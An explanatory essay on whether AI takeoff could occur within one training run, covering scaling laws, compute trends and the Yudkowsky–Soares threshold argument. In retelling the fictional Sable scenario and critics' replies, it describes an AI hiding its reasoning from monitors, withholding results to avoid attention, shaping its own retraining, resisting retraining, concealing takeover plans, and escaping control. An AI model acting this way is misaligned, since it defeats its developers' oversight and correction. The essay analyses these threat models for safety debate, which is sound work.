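# Could a sudden AI takeoff happen within a single training run, and can its timing be predicted?

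## What a training run is, and what would count as a sudden takeoff

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Researchers have long disagreed about how quickly it would happen and how much warning would come first. One view is that a takeoff could happen within a single training run, the months-long process that produces one AI model, and that nobody could predict its date or form. Judging that claim requires knowing how developers make a model and being clear about which of several meanings of "sudden" is intended.

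### The stages of a run

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which combine many simple calculations and whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is one continuous process in which software adjusts the weights, using data or tasks, to produce a finished model. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first.

The first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, 2.30 if it was 10%, and 4.61 if it was 1%. The average of these penalties is the loss. The software adjusts each weight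 slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Loss usually drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly, along curves that researchers can fit with formulas called scaling laws. Because the loss is an average over everything in the data, from spelling to mathematical proofs, researchers can't tell from it which skills the model has.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 outlines a current run. Anthropic pretrained on public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Then came post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. A large part of post-training at the leading companies is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a checking program or another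 model scores the attempts. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model therefore learns from its own attempts, whereas in pretraining it learns mostly from text that people wrote. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific review, reports the review's finding that gains in ability increasingly come from post-training.

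Throughout the run, the developer saves copies of the model called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Checkpoints protect the work against a crash, and each is a working model that engineers can load and test while the run continues. The developer learns about a half-trained model's abilities only from the loss and from tests on checkpoints. Most of the results in Anthropic's card come from the final snapshots.

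After training, Anthropic ran most of the tests on the 5.1 models itself, brought in outside evaluators for others, and monitored how the model behaved when its own staff used it. It then released one set of weights in two forms, Fable for general use with extra safeguards and Mythos for vetted users with fewer. The models' knowledge ends in June 2026 and the card is dated 1 September, so only two or three months separated the newest training data from publication. A finished model can be in use for some time before the public can try it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic decided against general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

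### How long runs last and how much computing they use

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, examined 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. They expect this growth to stop because a longer run must start earlier, with older technology. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date and must use the chips and algorithms available when the run starts. The amount of work done in a run of *L* years is proportional to *L*, but the technology is *L* years old by the end. If technology improves at a continuous rate *g*, the useful result is proportional to *L*·e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI, the research institute where both work, estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and computing per dollar 1.35-fold. This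 makes *g* about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months.

The uncertainty range for the limit on run length is wide, from 6 to 14 months, and Epoch's central estimate is that actual runs will reach the limit in May 2027. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year until then, that date implies frontier runs of about five months at the end of 2025 and a little over seven at the end of 2026.

The limit is soft. An earlier version of the calculation, in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), gave 14 to 15 months. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the theory with past runs and found that their lengths mostly fell within its bounds, but that the data did not support its account of how developers choose a length. The weakest assumption is probably that developers commit to their hardware and training methods at the start. Epoch now thinks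 that developers can add new chips during a run, and a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that engineers can resume a run from a checkpoint with an improved learning method. Such changes affect the definition of a run as well as its length. If a company stops a run, changes the algorithm and continues from the saved weights, whether that counts as one run or two is partly a matter of convention.

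The usual unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. The largest AI data centre that Epoch tracks has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in about three weeks and do about twelve times as much computation in 8.6 months. Larger runs may well have finished since Grok 4's, but developers now publish little about their models. For example, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

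### Fast and discontinuous are different things

Writers on takeoff measure it in different ways. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses an economic measure in *Arguments about fast takeoff*: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) measures capabilities, using the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson also separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, since businesses and governments may need years to put a capable system to use. Capability is the relevant measure for a claim about a single run, because even a very capable model has had little chance to affect the economy while it is still in training.

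CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes the speed of a takeoff, meaning how quickly AI improves, from its continuity, which is a measure of surprise. It allows for fast or slow takeoffs that are either continuous or discontinuous. A discontinuity in this sense is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, so rapid progress that stays on trend is continuous.

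A small invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Both columns give some score for AI ability, starting at 1.

| Month | Accelerating, no jump | Steady, with one jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| 22 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 23 | 24 | 30 |

The middle column follows the formula 24/(24 − *t*), where *t* is the month. The first doubling takes twelve months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Although the formula never changes, the score rises more in the last month than in the previous twenty-two combined, and a nine-month run from month 14 to month 23 would span a tenfold rise. No real quantity could follow the formula to month 24, where it becomes infinite. The right-hand column doubles every twelve months, but between months 22 and 23 it also jumps eightfold. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress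 around the development of AGI* measures discontinuities in years of progress at the old rate, and this jump equals three years. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

Someone who saw only the first year would have had trouble forecasting either column. Both had doubled once, and continuing at one doubling a year gives 3.8 for month 23, which is far too low in both cases. In the middle column, a better choice of curve would have given the right answer, and the readings at months 18 and 21 showed which curve to choose, but in the right-hand column no reading before the jump gave any sign of it.

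Davidson makes the same point about real AI. Even assuming no discontinuity, he gave takeoff about a 15% chance of lasting less than a year, because the step from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them may be small, and progress will probably be quick by then. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it but the slope is still dangerous for a skier. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that the gap between strong AI and overwhelming AI can be short and still count as continuous, if capability rises through it without sudden jumps.

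### The jump and the explosion

A second confusion is about when the sudden change happens. Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) gives separate names to two hypotheses that people often conflate as "hard takeoff". The first is sudden emergence, which Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines as a history of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a leap to an extremely capable one. The second is an explosive aftermath, which Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes as extremely rapid improvement to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists.

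Either could occur without the other. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, sorts well-known positions along similar lines. In its classification, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects both a discontinuity and an intelligence explosion, meaning a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI's own research. Christiano expects the explosion without the discontinuity, and the economist Robin Hanson expects neither. Hanson still expects growth to speed up until the economy doubles every few weeks or months.

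Garfinkel applied the distinction to training runs in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a public question-and-answer thread from 2020. If progress is highly continuous, he wrote, there is "not just one single consequential ML training run" in which a system looks harmless at the start and takes over the world at the end. There would be countless runs over several years, producing systems of middling ability, and each would be a chance to notice that something is wrong. His argument was about safety, but it also implies that anyone who claims a takeoff could happen within a single run has to show that one run could matter far more than all the runs before it.

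### Three readings of the claim

"A takeoff within one run" can mean at least three things, and they make different demands on the world.

In a jump by learning, training is ordinary throughout, but the model passes a critical threshold partway through. This requires a threshold effect, in which a small change in some underlying quantity produces a large change in outcome. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* compares this to a machine with missing gears, which does almost nothing until the last part goes in. It gives the example of emulating a human brain on a computer, where a project 99% of the way there would presumably have far less than 99% of a brain's abilities. Crossing the threshold would also have to improve a great many skills at once, since suddenly mastering arithmetic alone would not be a takeoff. Earlier models would have to fall short of the threshold, including those from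 the previous year, which on Epoch's trend had about a fifth of the computing power.

Inside the company, such a jump would appear as a checkpoint that scores far above the trend from earlier checkpoints, perhaps with little change in the loss. If the engineers rarely tested checkpoints, they might not discover the jump until they tested the finished model. Outsiders would see nothing unusual in the world or its AI products. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes fast takeoff in general as coming without much warning.

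For a jump to come from self-improvement, the model must change its own training during the run. Pretraining alone gives it no way to do this, because the model only outputs predictions. Someone would have to connect a checkpoint to the run and let it write training code, select data or invent tasks for reinforcement learning, or the model would have to gain that access without permission. The improvements would then have to build on each other within the months that remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the general conditions for a software-driven explosion, which also apply here, but over a shorter period. Further gains must not become steeply harder to find, ability must not reach a ceiling just above the human level, and the speed of progress must depend more on intelligence than on slow physical processes. The company's records would show changes to the run that came from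 the model, followed by growing gains in ability per unit of computing power. The scores of successive checkpoints might look like the table's middle column.

The remaining reading, a jump after the run, requires the least from training itself. The model may be entirely on trend when the run ends, and the takeoff starts when it is put to use. For this to happen, the model must either be good enough at AI research to speed up the development of its successors, or useful enough that many copies together make up for what each one lacks. Running many copies would be easy, since the chips that trained the model are free to run it once training stops. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls a large surplus of this kind a hardware overhang. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that AI would take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at practically all cognitive tasks to far surpassing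 them, mainly because so much AI labour would then be available for AI research.

Someone watching only the loss and the checkpoints would notice nothing odd in this case. The signs would come later, when better models arrived at shorter intervals and research sped up at the company that owns them. In its card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic assesses how much Mythos 5.1 accelerates the company's own AI research. People outside the company would depend on such reports for as long as it kept its best model private.

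The readings can also combine. A jump by learning might unexpectedly produce the first model able to set off an explosion after its run, combining sudden emergence with explosive aftermath. An explosion could also begin from a model whose abilities everyone had expected for years.

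## The argument that a critical threshold could be crossed without warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, make the best-known case for a jump in AI capabilities that nobody sees coming. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligent AI made with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. In the book's online supplement, they answer the question "Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?" with "Probably".

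Proponents argue that small changes in an underlying quantity sometimes have enormous effects, and that something like this seems to have happened when our ancestors became human. Nobody knows which change in the brain was responsible, so they conclude that nobody can say how far today's AI is from a similar point. Some of these steps are much better supported than others.

### Chain reactions

Proponents of this argument compare the threshold to the one in nuclear fission. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons has 1,000·*k*^*n* of them after *n* generations. After a thousand generations, the reaction has died out if *k* is 0.99, but has grown to about 21 million neutrons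 if *k* is 1.01. A little more uranium is enough to raise *k* from 0.99 to 1.01, though individual collisions work the same way at both values.

So gradual causes can have sudden effects, but fission also shows that people can predict a sharp threshold. If an outside source adds *S* neutrons per generation, a pile of uranium with *k* below 1 settles at *S*/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is ten times *S* when *k* is 0.9, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. The reading climbs steeply near the threshold, and its reciprocal falls towards zero in a straight line as *k* rises. In Chicago in 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team took readings like these as they stacked their pile, and worked out in advance which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. They knew from theory what to measure. A threshold comes without warning only if people don't know which quantity controls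 it, or can't measure it.

### Human and chimpanzee brains

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers could cross a critical threshold without warning, and their main evidence is the human brain. It has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, with no extra module for engineering. Its prefrontal cortex is more developed and some of its wiring differs, but the chief anatomical difference is that it is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans have been to the moon and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable.

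It is less clear how much of that gap comes from the brain itself. Humans had brains of about the modern size for a few hundred thousand years before anyone built a rocket. During that time they developed language, farming, writing and science, and each generation could build on what the previous one knew. Someone who grew up without human contact would have a full-sized brain but no prospect of inventing calculus. Much of the difference between a chimpanzee and an astronaut therefore built up long after the brain reached its modern size.

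Humans may still have crossed a threshold. A species accumulates knowledge only if it learns more than it forgets, and even a slight surplus can let it go on learning indefinitely, much as neutrons multiply once *k* passes 1. But this growth took humans thousands of generations, and language models start with the written results. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that because AI had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the outset, there is no guarantee that any of these will act as a threshold for it.

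Another difficulty is that natural selection favored survival and reproduction, and any human talent for technology was a by-product. Christiano has long argued that this makes the human case a poor guide to AI, because developers look for useful abilities on purpose and should find weak versions of them early. But it also supports the argument that a threshold could be crossed without warning. Human brains evolved without any selection for nuclear physics or programming and turned out to be capable of both, so a general ability can extend far beyond the tasks that produced it. Developers who tested a model only on the skills they had trained could miss much of what it can do.

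Size alone can't be the explanation, since whales have larger brains than humans. AI models have also already grown by far more than the factor of four between chimpanzee and human brains. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That would be a 1,200-fold increase in four years, or more than five successive fourfold increases. Each new model was much more capable than the last, but none set off a takeoff.

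Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the decisive change in human evolution may have been something other than brain size. It might have been the ability to communicate, the ability to grasp abstract concepts, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at the same time. For AI, the last missing piece might be long-term memory, the ability to keep learning after training, or enough skill at AI research to build better AI. They say a model three or four times larger might be enough, but it might also take a new architecture and a decade of research.

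Nobody has an accepted theory of which ingredients general intelligence needs, so this step is hard to dispute. But it supports less than their phrase "flying blind" might suggest. Not knowing where a threshold lies isn't evidence that one lies ahead, and we can still estimate the odds of crossing one. Suppose that a threshold exists, that it depends only on the computing power used in training, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next millionfold increase (on a logarithmic scale). At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, next year's largest runs would have about a 12% chance of crossing it. This estimate depends on those assumptions, and it should be lower for anyone who doubts that a threshold exists. But it illustrates the sort of conclusion the argument can support, which is that a jump is possible in the next large run but unlikely in any particular one.

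### Easy calls, hard calls and fire alarms

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions and wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about atomic weapons, but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. They think it is easy to predict that smarter-than-human AI will arrive but hard to predict when, and note that AI progress has surprised many forecasters. They also stress that not knowing when something will happen is different from knowing that it is far away.

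Yudkowsky had gone further in a 2017 essay, arguing that there would never be a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish more than they fear the fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

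He argued that with AI, every sign would stay open to dispute. When a machine does something impressive, people can always decide that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most experts also judge how far away advanced AI is by their own knowledge and today's tools, but when it arrives depends on what the leading group knows and the tools it will have by then.

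Yudkowsky illustrated this with a conference panel whose members had mostly agreed that artificial general intelligence was a long way off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60% on these puzzles. A few months later, the best score was around 70%.

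A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. At the start, the expected number of rolls is twenty. After a hundred failed rolls, the expected number is still twenty more, and this remains true just before the roll that succeeds. If breakthroughs in AI arrive like this, a forecast made the day before a breakthrough will look like one made ten years earlier.

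Real research differs from rolling a die in that partial results accumulate and some people can see them. In 1939 Fermi thought there was a 90% chance that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but Yudkowsky notes that Fermi knew how to build the Chicago pile three months before it was finished. Only people outside the project lacked warning. Yudkowsky's essay therefore makes a good case that there will be no sign everyone agrees on. It gives weaker support to the claim that nobody could see a jump coming, and no reason to expect a jump within a single training run.

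### The sharp left turn and the story of Sable

In 2022 Soares used the term "sharp left turn" for what he expected to happen when an AI crossed the threshold. Its abilities would begin to carry over to a very wide range of new problems, but the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not. This argument was also modelled on human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to pass on their genes, and the abilities it gave them later let their descendants learn physics, but those descendants also invented contraception, which lets them avoid passing on their genes.

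*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison. It argues that human intelligence has been a huge success by evolution's measure, because there are now so many of us. If intelligence usually turned species away from reproduction, we should expect to find traces of clever species that died out, such as ruined cities built by the ancestors of elephants. This objection applies only to Soares's claim about goals. It doesn't dispute his claim that ability broadens suddenly, which is the one that matters for takeoff, and it assumes that human intelligence made an enormous difference. But Soares's evidence for a sudden broadening is the same single case, with the same problems of culture and selection.

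The clearest picture of such a turn is the fictional scenario in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic has built Sable, a model with a human-like long-term memory. Sable reasons in lists of 16,384 numbers where most models use words, and it performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which the book calls parallel scaling. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, after Galvanic finishes training Sable, it runs the model for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI. Sable works on a set of hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the book came out.

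AI in Context, which made a 40-minute video about the book, quotes the key passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its own retelling*. At a hundred of these lists per second on each GPU, Sable produces more than a trillion of them overnight. If each were worth one word, a person thinking for sixteen hours a day would need about fourteen thousand years to get through them. Sable accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that they form a kind of new language. Galvanic's safeguards, which worked on its earlier models, no longer recognise dangerous thoughts. Sable solves a few of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would attract attention. It also repeats certain thoughts so that Galvanic's next round of training, planned for the following day, will strengthen them. Later, copies of Sable escape the company's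 control and eventually take over the world.

The sixteen hours are a long session of use, though people often describe this as a model waking up during training. As AI in Context point out, the book's Sable doesn't retrain itself. Its store of thoughts grows overnight, and the change reaches the weights only through the next day's training. The story is thus mostly about a jump after the training run, followed by a small element of self-improvement. It is little evidence of whether ordinary training could carry a model past a threshold partway through.

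In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that, of the plausible paths, they chose an especially slow and comprehensible one for the book. They could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story would have gone straight to superintelligence.

In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander (2025), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls parallel scaling a deus ex machina. He doesn't find it especially implausible, but he considers it an extra assumption that happens to turn a story of many slowly improving AIs into one in which a single AI flips from safe to dangerous at a particular moment. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, he writes, this is their real disagreement with everyone else, and they should have argued for it. The video makers left it out because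 they wanted to show that risky scenarios don't need a major breakthrough in design. Their Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own weights. It does need permission or opportunity to retrain itself, however, so they have replaced one assumption with another.

### Would earlier models give the game away?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, doesn't believe that a safety method will work one day and fail completely after sixteen hours of extra training on 200,000 GPUs. He argued that making a model larger requires a whole new training run, whereas the extra training in the story is tiny compared with the training that came before.

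A rough calculation supports Barak. If the GPUs were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of peak speed, the whole session would take about 5×10^24 operations, or 1% of the computing power that went into Grok 4. It would be surprising if ordinary learning produced a new kind of mind in the last 1% of a run. But the comparison doesn't quite fit the story, in which Sable changes by thinking for a very long time with a new technique. How much a finished model gains from more thinking time is a separate question from how much it gains from more training. Someone also pointed out in reply to Barak that methods that work well at a small scale often fail at a larger one. Barak agreed that things can get worse with scale, but said that developers would be able to see it happening.

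Barak's broader argument starts from how quickly successive models improve. The research organisation METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need, and Barak described that length as growing roughly fourfold a year. At this rate, going from tasks of one working day to tasks of a working month takes a little over two years. He expects similar gaps between an AI that matches a top hacker, one that matches a top team and one that matches the best national agencies. Several companies would release models along the way. If those models tended to deceive people or pursue their own goals, he thinks they would cause visible and growing harm well before any of them could take over. Current AI isn't perfect at anything, so he sees no reason to expect it to be perfect at hiding. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, since humanity could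 have many chances to respond and waste them all.

The replies mostly accepted that progress would be gradual but disputed that it would be visible. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of deceptive behaviour in AI expected observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models became better at recognising tests, which would look like success. Another commenter imagined an AI whose estimate of its chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act once the estimate reaches 23%. Nothing would happen for twenty-two days, even though the estimate was rising throughout.

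That example shows how *behaviour* could change abruptly without any jump in ability. It also assumes that the AI conceals its intentions perfectly and that nobody can measure the rising quantity, and Barak disputes both assumptions. But a claim about takeoff within one run concerns ability, and there his point about successive models remains strong. A threshold that surprised everybody would have to lie between two neighbouring generations of models, with almost no trace of it in the earlier one.

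### Does the case need a discontinuity?

*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Asterisk magazine, argues that their whole case depends on a sudden break in AI progress. They claim that humanity gets only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, but in her view this follows only if existing AI is so unlike superintelligence that nobody can learn from it. The book spends just two sentences of its introduction on fast takeoff. Collier notes that progress has been rapid but has followed fairly predictable scaling laws. She also recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and Einstein's, and says that it has spent plenty of time there.

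Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely but unnecessary to the case for danger. He points out that the book's scenario has no explosion until after Sable controls the planet, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their case didn't depend on one. He compares the situation to a large asteroid heading for Earth that we can try to deflect only once, even though everything engineers have learned about spacecraft is relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that rapid self-improvement is "decently likely", but their argument for extinction requires only that AI keeps improving, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses us.

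In her reply to Harms, Collier conceded that she had been wrong to treat a full intelligence explosion as the premise. She stood by a narrower objection, that the story makes sense only if Sable is radically different from earlier AI, since it acquires both the wish to escape and the ability to plan it overnight. She also did not accept that there is a single level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world. She thought there might be a wide range between exceeding human experts and being able to defeat humanity, and that much within that range would depend on how people respond and on laboratory experiments that take time.

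A defender of the book replied that almost nothing about Sable is fundamentally new. The book mentions that models had produced thoughts about avoiding retraining as early as 2024. The defender compared Sable's technical novelties to the changes between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its first reasoning models, which introduced training on tool use, reinforcement learning on hard problems and large amounts of AI-generated data, all in about one generation. The defender conceded that reality would probably be a bit more continuous than the story. Another commenter took a middle position, agreeing that Sable's new way of thinking raises its abilities and defeats its safeguards in a single step, and adding that a more continuous story might have avoided this.

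Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a discontinuity. If it means a jump well above the earlier trend, then Sable would not qualify if its abilities were only slightly above that trend, even if the small difference made escape possible. The book doesn't describe Sable's abilities in a way that can be compared with a trend, so readers can't tell from the story whether Sable was a discontinuity. And if Harms is right that the argument for danger holds at any takeoff speed, then accepting that argument gives no reason to expect a jump within one training run.

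### Steady progress and sudden outcomes

The philosopher William MacAskill made a related criticism in a short review, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period, when AI moves from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. In his view, people could use each generation of AI during that time to help make the next one safe, and they would learn what the first superintelligent systems would be like.

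Bensinger doubts that the climb will be so orderly. He argues that trends tend to predict progress for a few years, until something changes and another trend becomes more useful. Researchers can often find a measure that rose smoothly throughout, but only in hindsight, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which measure it will be. He also argues that a smooth climb would still be dangerous. If a ruler gives a general only one new soldier a day, the general will eventually be able to stage a coup, and loyalty tests from when a coup was impossible may be weak evidence of the general's loyalty once it is possible.

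In his response to Bensinger, MacAskill wrote that he too expects massive acceleration. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at the current rate, and he gives much larger explosions a probability of 10 to 20%. He and Bensinger therefore agree that AI could improve very fast, but disagree about how much people could learn and do along the way.

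Others answered MacAskill with the history of computer chess, in which steady progress led to a sudden change in who won. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, observed that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year for forty years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, but ten years later could expect to lose 90%.

The Elo system makes it possible to check how sudden. A player who is rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An expected score of 90% corresponds to a lead of 382 points, and one of 10% to a deficit of 382, so the computer has to gain 764 points in all. At exactly 50 points a year, this takes about fifteen years:

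| Years after the grandmaster's expected score was 90% | Grandmaster's lead in Elo points | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 382 | 90% |
| 5 | 132 | 68% |
| 10 | −118 | 34% |
| 15 | −368 | 11% |

A reversal within ten years would need about 76 points a year, so Jones's round figures don't quite fit together, but he is still right that a score can swing from one extreme to the other while the underlying ability rises in a straight line. Anyone could have predicted the chess crossover to within a few years, because ratings measured the underlying ability well and a known formula related them to the outcome. Nobody has a comparable measure or formula for an outcome like "can outwit humanity".

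In nine months at the historical pace, a chess program gains about 38 points, which changes its opponent's expected score by at most five or six percentage points. To cut that score from 90% to 10% within a single nine-month training run, the program would have to improve about twenty times as fast. A fivefold acceleration, the upper end of MacAskill's best-guess range, would still leave a transition of three years, or several runs. The transition could be narrower for other abilities, particularly for tasks in which a single mistake means failure. But steady progress can produce a takeoff within one run only if the run adds a lot of ability relative to the width of the threshold.

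## What scaling laws predict about a run, and what they leave open

Elo ratings make it possible to say how much a chess program gains in nine months. For language models, the closest equivalent that researchers can forecast is loss. The best-known formula for it comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and fitted one curve to their final losses:

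*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents *a* and *b* are well below 1, so these terms shrink slowly as *N* and *D* grow. For example, doubling the data reduces *B*/*D*^*b* by only about 22%.

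The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the formula with the original constants fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 shifted the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658. Some are still imprecise, and the standard error of *B* is more than half its value. DeepMind's advice to increase model size and data at equal rates still holds with the corrected values, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust.

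### One run in numbers

DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With *N* fixed at that size, the corrected formula gives these losses for different amounts of data:

| Share of the data | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.082 | 0.405 | 2.304 |
| 10% | 0.082 | 0.175 | 2.073 |
| 50% | 0.082 | 0.097 | 1.996 |
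| 90% | 0.082 | 0.078 | 1.977 |
| 100% | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Loss falls by 0.099 between 10% and 100% of the data, but only 0.003 of that comes in the last tenth of the run.

GPT-3, from two years earlier, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 2.009 for a model of that size trained on that much data. (GPT-3's real loss isn't comparable, because OpenAI used different text.) This predicted loss is 0.035 higher than Chinchilla's, a gap about a third the size of the predicted drop over the last 90% of Chinchilla's run. With DeepMind's original unrounded constants, the gap is 0.056 and the drop is 0.13, so the gap is a little over 40% of the drop.

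Loss therefore falls more during a single run than it does between the final models of successive generations, but much of that fall only brings the new model to the previous model's loss. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla matched GPT-3's loss after about 35% of its training data. A successor to a model like Chinchilla that used five times the computing power, which is Epoch AI's estimate of a year's growth, would match its predecessor's loss after about 24% of its data and finish 0.039 lower. In a nine-month run, the successor would have a lower loss than any earlier model for nearly seven months.

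These mid-run figures are approximate because the formula describes finished runs. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how far the software moves the weights at each step, as a run goes on. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a checkpoint taken at 10% has a higher loss than a complete run on the same amount of data, because its learning rate is still high. The real model therefore catches up with its predecessor somewhat later than the formula implies, and more of its improvement comes towards the end, when the scheduled reduction in the learning rate makes loss fall faster.

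A small difference in loss can mean a large difference in test scores. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, was trained with the same computing power as Chinchilla, but it had a larger network and less data. By the formula, its loss is only 0.026 higher. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, which was more than seven percentage points better than Gopher.

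### How well developers predict loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the final loss of GPT-4, then a frontier model, on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of small models trained with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any of that run's partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

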